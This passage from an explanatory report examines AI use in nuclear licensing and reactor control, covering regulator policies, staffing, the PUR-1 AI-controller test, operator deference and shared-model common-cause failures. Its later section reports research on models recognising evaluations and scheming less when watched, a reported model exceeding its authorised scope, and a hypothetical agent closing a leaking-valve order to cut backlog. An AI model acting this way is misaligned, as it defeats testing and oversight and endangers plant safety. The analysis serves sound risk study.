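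**Canada.** The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or assessments related to them, and it appears to apply to the CNSC. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, and a human must make the final decision at the top two levels. The Commission's members would make a licensing decision in any case, so the directive matters more for the staff assessments they rely on.

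**United Kingdom.** The government's 2025 AI guidance for public bodies calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. ONR does not seem to have published its own detailed rules on how inspectors may use AI in an assessment.

None of these policies specifically addresses the applicant and the regulator using the same model. If the model tends to confuse safety limits with operating ranges, it may introduce the error into the application and then miss it in the review, which would be a common-cause failure. The regulator could reduce this risk by asking applicants which models they used for which sections, and having people review those sections without AI.

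Regulators also get technical help from the same laboratories that develop AI for applicants. Harter spent four years building the reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, and his laboratory is helping to develop tools that draft applications. The United States has a small pool of experts, and the independence of a review depends partly on those experts not all trusting the same tools. This doesn't suggest that anyone's judgement is biased.

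### Whether the regulators have enough people

If applicants can write faster with AI, regulators have more to read. A review team that falls behind can hire more people, check less thoroughly or use AI too.

The NRC is not in a good position to hire. It had roughly 2,800 employees in early 2025, and press reports since then describe hundreds of departures. Executive Order 14300 called for staff cuts as part of a reorganisation, although it allowed some functions to grow. Experience also matters more here than headcount, because a reviewer who has spent 25 years on reactor cooling may notice an error in a plausible paragraph that two new employees with a good AI tool might miss.

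The NRC also has less outside scrutiny. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to 15 independent experts that Congress established in 1957, has traditionally examined each application to build or run a power reactor, mostly in public meetings. The executive order directed the agency to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires and to concentrate its reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the committee's role by rule.

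The argument for the change is reasonable, because the committee's time is limited and the tenth identical microreactor probably does not need the same attention as the first. But if an applicant used AI to adapt an approved application to a new site, any errors would be in the details that had changed. The new application would look routine, and a committee that reviewed only novel designs might never examine it.

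The committee's members also question the applicant's engineers in person, which soon shows, as a written review cannot, whether the engineers understand their own analysis. NRC staff put most of their questions in writing, and an applicant can use AI to draft the answers. As AI gets better at this, written answers will become weaker evidence of what the applicant's people know.

AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* raises a related concern about shortened licensing deadlines. A reviewer who suspects that an applicant does not understand a chapter needs time to follow up, and a fixed deadline makes it harder to ask another round of questions.

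There is less public evidence about the other two regulators. ONR has roughly 700 staff and the CNSC roughly a thousand, and both recover much of their cost from the companies they regulate. These fees help them pay for more reviewers when work increases, but do not ensure that they can find people who understand both reactors and machine learning. The NRC also charges fees, and this did not prevent it from losing staff. Neither ONR nor the CNSC seems to have published how many of its specialists can assess a machine-learning model.

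A regulator with few staff could still test whether an applicant's engineers understand their application. It could pick ten important claims at random and ask the responsible engineers to explain each one in person, without AI. If the engineers did not understand 20% of the important claims, the chance of finding at least one of those would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The test might take a day or two, and an applicant that expected it would have a reason to make sure its engineers had done the thinking themselves.

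## Experiments with AI in reactor control, and what more capable AI would change

Researchers have also tried AI on reactor controls, mostly in simulation and at least once on a real but very small reactor. The main projects differ in how much they let the AI do:

| Project | Plant | What the AI could do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1, Purdue University | Real research reactor | Move one auxiliary rod | Test announced as completed in July 2026 |
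| AGN-201, Idaho State University | Real training reactor | Detect anomalies | Demonstrated in 2023 |
| Load-following controllers | Simulated reactors | Adjust boron or control drums | Simulations completed |
| Small language model | Simulated reactor | Choose control-rod movements | Simulations completed |
| GPT-4o assistant | Test rig with heaters and no reactor | Answer operators' questions | Demonstrated |
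| Controllers for microreactors with few staff | None in service | Choose or rank control actions | In development |

### An AI controller on a real reactor

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the test on PUR-1, in Indiana. The team linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. At first an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho. The team then added a reinforcement-learning model, a type of AI that learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand. The announcement contains no figures for how long the test lasted or how steady the power was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model did better than the ordinary loop.

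*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same equipment. Readings leave the reactor through a data diode. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, where a motor moves an auxiliary rod that holds indium foils. The AI has no connection to the three main control rods, and the safety systems can still shut the reactor down.

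Limits on reactivity probably protect the reactor as much as the diode. A small share of neutrons appear seconds after the fissions that led to them, and these delayed neutrons keep power changes slow enough to control. If added reactivity exceeds that share, power can rise too fast for anyone to respond. Theos and colleagues calculate a share of about 0.75% for PUR-1. According to a 2014 NRC document on an operator examination, the licence then limited added reactivity to 0.4% for any one secured experiment and 0.5% for all experiments together. Those limits may have changed, but under similar ones, no command to the auxiliary rod could add enough reactivity to a steadily running reactor to exceed the delayed neutron share.

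PUR-1 is also tiny. According to a safety analysis on the NRC website, losing the cooling water might damage the fuel only at 166 times PUR-1's power of 12 kilowatts. A large power reactor produces about 250,000 times as much heat as PUR-1. The test is good evidence that AI can adjust a reactor through a tightly restricted channel, but weak evidence about plants where a mistake could damage fuel.

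When Purdue replaced PUR-1's old controls with conventional digital ones, it applied to the NRC for a licence amendment and tested the new system side by side with the old. It does not seem to have applied for an amendment for the AI controller. Idaho National Laboratory says the approach fits NRC requirements because the AI works alongside the safety controls rather than replacing them. Purdue probably treated the auxiliary rod as an experiment, which a licensee can often approve itself. That classification is reasonable, although the NRC defines a reactor's controls as equipment that directly affects reactivity, and the rod does.

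This arrangement depends on careful local review. In April 2026 an NRC inspector found that PUR-1 staff had run an experiment using a procedure the responsible committee had not approved, according to a list published by TRTR, an association of research reactors. No public information links that experiment to the AI test.

### What the research reactors revealed

PUR-1 has a digital twin, a virtual copy of the reactor that updates with live data. In one trial, operators twice raised power to 10%, then to 65%, and brought it back to zero. The twin's predictions differed from measured power by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to control rod calibration and to errors passed from one model to the next. A controller that had to keep a reactor between 95% and 100% of full power could not rely on predictions that far off, although it could use measured power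 instead.

The team also ran into problems that probably would not have appeared in a simulator. The sensor that tracked the auxiliary rod picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave false positions until the team moved the sensor. Encrypting and sending the reactor's data took 390 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, and the three-dimensional display sometimes could not finish in the time left.

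Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes a related controller that chooses actions in four steps:

1. Learned models identify what the reactor is doing and check the sensors for anomalies.
2. Fixed rules limit which actions the controller may consider.
3. Another learned model forecasts the effect of each remaining action.
4. A scoring system rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

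The fixed rules in step 2 deserve more trust than the safety check in step 4. The check can reject a dangerous action only if the forecast is right, so a single error in the learned model can make a dangerous action look good and also let it pass the check.

Researchers at Idaho State University built a digital twin of the AGN-201 reactor. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) calls it the first to try real-time anomaly detection on a research reactor. The software monitored the reactor but did not control it. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) traces the Purdue test back to this work, so going from monitoring a reactor to adjusting one took about three years.

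### Controllers and language models in simulation

Many of the simulated experiments concern load following, which means adjusting a reactor's power to match demand. A predictive controller can do this well by repeatedly calculating the best series of actions, but the calculation is slow. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) therefore trains a faster learned model to imitate such a controller on a simplified pressurised water reactor. The model is given the turbine's demand 30 minutes ahead and decides when to add boron to the coolant or dilute the boron already there. In the simulation these are a human operator's actions, so the AI takes over a decision that conventional automation leaves to people.

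A model that imitates a safe controller will not necessarily stay within the same limits. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), which addresses the same problem, treats strict compliance with the core's safety limits as essential. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* is more cautious, keeping the conventional controller in place and using AI only to add a signal to it. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues gave AI the more direct role of turning a simulated microreactor's control drums, rotating cylinders that absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on their position.

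*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a language model of 360 million parameters, very small by current standards. Given a target power, the model wrote control-rod movements, which a simulator carried out. It came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs after training on 1,000 examples, and in 92% after training on 100,000.

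The version with the most training ended within 10% of the target in all 2,000 runs. By the formula for failure-free tests, this supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it would miss by more than 10% no more than once in about 670 demands. Bye notes that nuclear control needs failure rates nearer one in a million. The task was also a single step under normal conditions. Lee and colleagues say the model should be one part of a system with independent checks.

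The model also used one group of control rods for 76% of its actions, although nobody had designed it to favor that group and only 30% of its training examples used it. Lee and colleagues think this strategy is more reliable, and they may be right. But an operator who had studied the training examples would have expected the model to use that group less often.

Larger language models have mostly had an advisory role. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a heated test rig connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which interprets operators' questions and calculates quantities such as total power use. PUR-1 has a similar assistant that uses logs, technical specifications and live data to answer questions, and shows the passages it used.

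Other projects are more ambitious but further from use. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, outlines a controller that predicts a reactor's behaviour faster than real time. Slides on the NRC website present it as a way to run microreactors with little or no on-site staff. *GURU* (2026) sets out a research plan for operating a transportable microreactor under human supervision. Its learned models would rank the options, but the choice between them would rest on validated physics. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes the hope that staff in one control room could monitor several reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away.

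### When operators have good reason to defer

All of these systems are narrow, and their developers gave them little authority. A more capable system could weaken human control even if it had no more authority than these, because people would have good reason to follow its advice.

In the earlier example of a control-room adviser, when exactly one of the adviser and the crew was wrong, the adviser was right about ten times out of eleven. If a later version were wrong in one event out of 20,000 and the crew were still wrong in one out of 20, the crew would be right in about one of every thousand such disagreements. The adviser's record would then justify the operators' trust, so that trust would not be automation bias.

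Whether an operator should still refuse depends on what a refusal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong when the two disagree, *A* the harm from approving bad advice and *R* the harm from refusing good advice. Refusing makes sense if:

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

With *p* at one in 1,000, the operator should refuse only if approving bad advice would be at least about 1,000 times as harmful as refusing good advice. That can easily be true in normal operation. Suppose the AI recommends keeping the reactor running despite an odd reading, and refusing means shutting down for a day. The lost electricity might be worth a million dollars, while a damaged core would cost billions, so the operator should refuse. In an emergency, refusing good advice could also damage the core. The two harms, *A* and *R*, are then similar, and the operator should nearly always approve.

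In the United States, section 50.54(y) should preserve human judgement here by requiring a senior operator to approve an emergency departure from the licence. It applies when refusing is most dangerous. The rule requires only approval, so it fails when the operator doesn't understand the action and approves it because the AI is usually right. The record would look the same as if the operator had understood it.

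Britain's Licence Condition 26 requires more: qualified people must control and supervise the operation. But a licensee would show compliance largely through its operators' training and competence, and competent operators might be the first to notice that the AI is better than they are. Canadian certification has the same weakness, because it tests what people know and cannot show whether they used that knowledge in a particular decision. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight.

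Deferring to the AI might still make the plant safer overall. The danger is that the licensee counts the operator's approval as a separate layer of protection. If the crew caught nine of every ten AI mistakes, one event in 200,000 would end in an uncorrected mistake. If the crew caught only one in ten, about one event in 22,000 would. A safety case based on the first figure would understate the risk ninefold if the second were correct.

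### One model at many plants

Plants now differ in their staff, software and habits, so a mistake in judgement at one is usually not repeated at others. Sharing a general-purpose AI model could change this. Suppose 50 plants use the same model to decide which valve repairs can wait, and it wrongly predicts how one type of valve wears out. Every plant with that valve could postpone the same repair. The plants might make fewer mistakes in total than before, but they would be much more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

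The same thing can happen inside one plant. A single model might plan maintenance, rank alarms and advise the crew. If it was wrong about a valve, it could postpone the valve's repair, rank its alarm near the bottom of the list and recommend relying on it in an accident. Suppose each of the three tasks fails to deal with a fault one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a defect in the model that affects all three tasks, they fail together about one time in 1,000.

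Reviews under existing rules on common-cause failure and defence in depth should catch this problem, but they concentrate on plant equipment, and a licensee may regard the model as office software. The maintenance planner, alarm ranker and adviser could each pass as a minor change because a person makes the final decision, without anyone checking whether they all use the same model.

The rules for changing a plant also apply to one licensee at a time. A company that would be the fiftieth to use a model does not have to consider the other 49 users. The regulators' 2024 joint paper mentioned the danger of many licensees using the same model but created no duty to address it.

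In the United States, Part 21 of the NRC's regulations requires licensees and their suppliers to report defects in safety equipment that could create a substantial hazard, so that other plants can check theirs. A general-purpose AI model that a plant bought as office software would probably fall outside this rule, and its developer might not know which plants used it.

A shared error could also affect plants through the electricity grid. If it caused 20 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each to trip at once, the grid would lose 20 gigawatts of supply. Reactors normally draw power from the grid to run their cooling equipment after a shutdown. If the loss of supply caused a blackout, all 20 might need their backup generators at the same time.

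If every plant uses the same model, a fault found at one can be fixed at all of them. Licensees could keep much of this benefit and limit the danger by making sure that at least one important check at each plant does not use the shared model. Someone would need to keep a list of where the model was used, and none of the three countries seems to require one.

### Models that recognise tests or exceed their task

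Tests of an AI system are useful only if it behaves the same way afterwards, and research on general-purpose models gives some reason to doubt that it will. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they recognised a test. Both studies used models now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

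Models have also gone beyond what their developers authorised. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These are general-purpose models, not plant controllers. A small network that turns sensor readings into a rod position has probably learned nothing about tests and has no other task to move on to. The problem becomes relevant if a licensee uses a general-purpose model to advise a crew or plan work.

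For a control-room adviser, the main check would be validation with crews in a simulator. If the adviser ran on safety equipment, the stricter rules on software testing would apply too. Both checks depend on the licensee's assumption that good behaviour in the simulator will continue in the plant. A capable model might easily tell the two apart and could then behave differently in the plant. Theos and colleagues found missing values, noise and outliers in real data from the PUR-1 reactor, which a clean simulation would not contain. Testers could use recordings from real plants instead, but very few exist of serious accidents.

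A model that works well on clean data and badly on noisy data would create the same false confidence, even if it didn't detect that it was being tested. This is probably the more common problem, and licensees can reduce it by adding realistic noise to their tests. The noise would also make it harder for a more capable model to distinguish a test from real operation.

Network isolation is the best existing protection against a model that exceeds its task. At PUR-1, the AI could not move the main control rods because nothing connected it to them. Isolation fails when a model has broader permissions than its approved task needs. Suppose a plant approves an AI agent to draft work orders, but the agent's account can also close them. The agent could then close an order for a leaking valve to reduce the backlog without crossing any network barrier. The plant's review of the agent would also be wrong,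 because it assumed the agent could only write drafts.

OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can find such behaviour before release. A licensee cannot rely on this, because the nuclear regulators do not license AI developers and have no authority over when they release a model. The licensee would have to test the model's permissions itself, preferably by checking what the model's account allows it to do, and not only what the model has done so far.

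### Why the risk may stay small

There is a good case that none of this will matter much for many years. Researchers have worked on neural-network control of nuclear plants since at least the 1990s, but according to Lee and colleagues, the industry has kept machine learning out of direct control. The IAEA expects that moving from research to operation will depend on the industry's safety culture, a sound business case, regulators' readiness and public acceptance. Any of these could slow adoption and give regulators time to see how the technology performs.

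Plants may also have little reason to put a general model in control. A reactor that needs smoother load following can use a small model with a few inputs and one output. Bye points out that with many learned models, engineers can check whether the same input always gives the same output, and can confine and test the models much like other software. This is harder with language models. In reactors with strong passive safety, even a bad command might do little harm if the design limits how much reactivity the controller can add.

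AI could also prevent accidents. An advisory system that caught even some human mistakes, like those at Three Mile Island, could be worth having despite its own errors.

Bye accepts that AI has many uses but thinks that people will always have a role in safety-related operations, because some design assumptions will turn out to be wrong. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which automatic software acted on readings from a faulty sensor and the pilots could not recover. The software was not AI, but its designers had relied on pilots to respond correctly to a failure that was hard to recognise.

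The argument that AI poses little risk is more convincing for reactor controls than for the work around them. Physical barriers protect the controls, which the industry has been slow to change, but AI tools for documents spread through much of the American fleet within a year. Bye warns that a tool for searching past events could become part of the control loop if someone used it to advise operators in real time. Many of the plants where this could happen are large, older reactors that still depend on pumps, power and people to stay safe. The more immediate risk is probably that a plant adopts a general model for office work and gradually comes to rely on it to run the reactor, without anyone reviewing it for that job.
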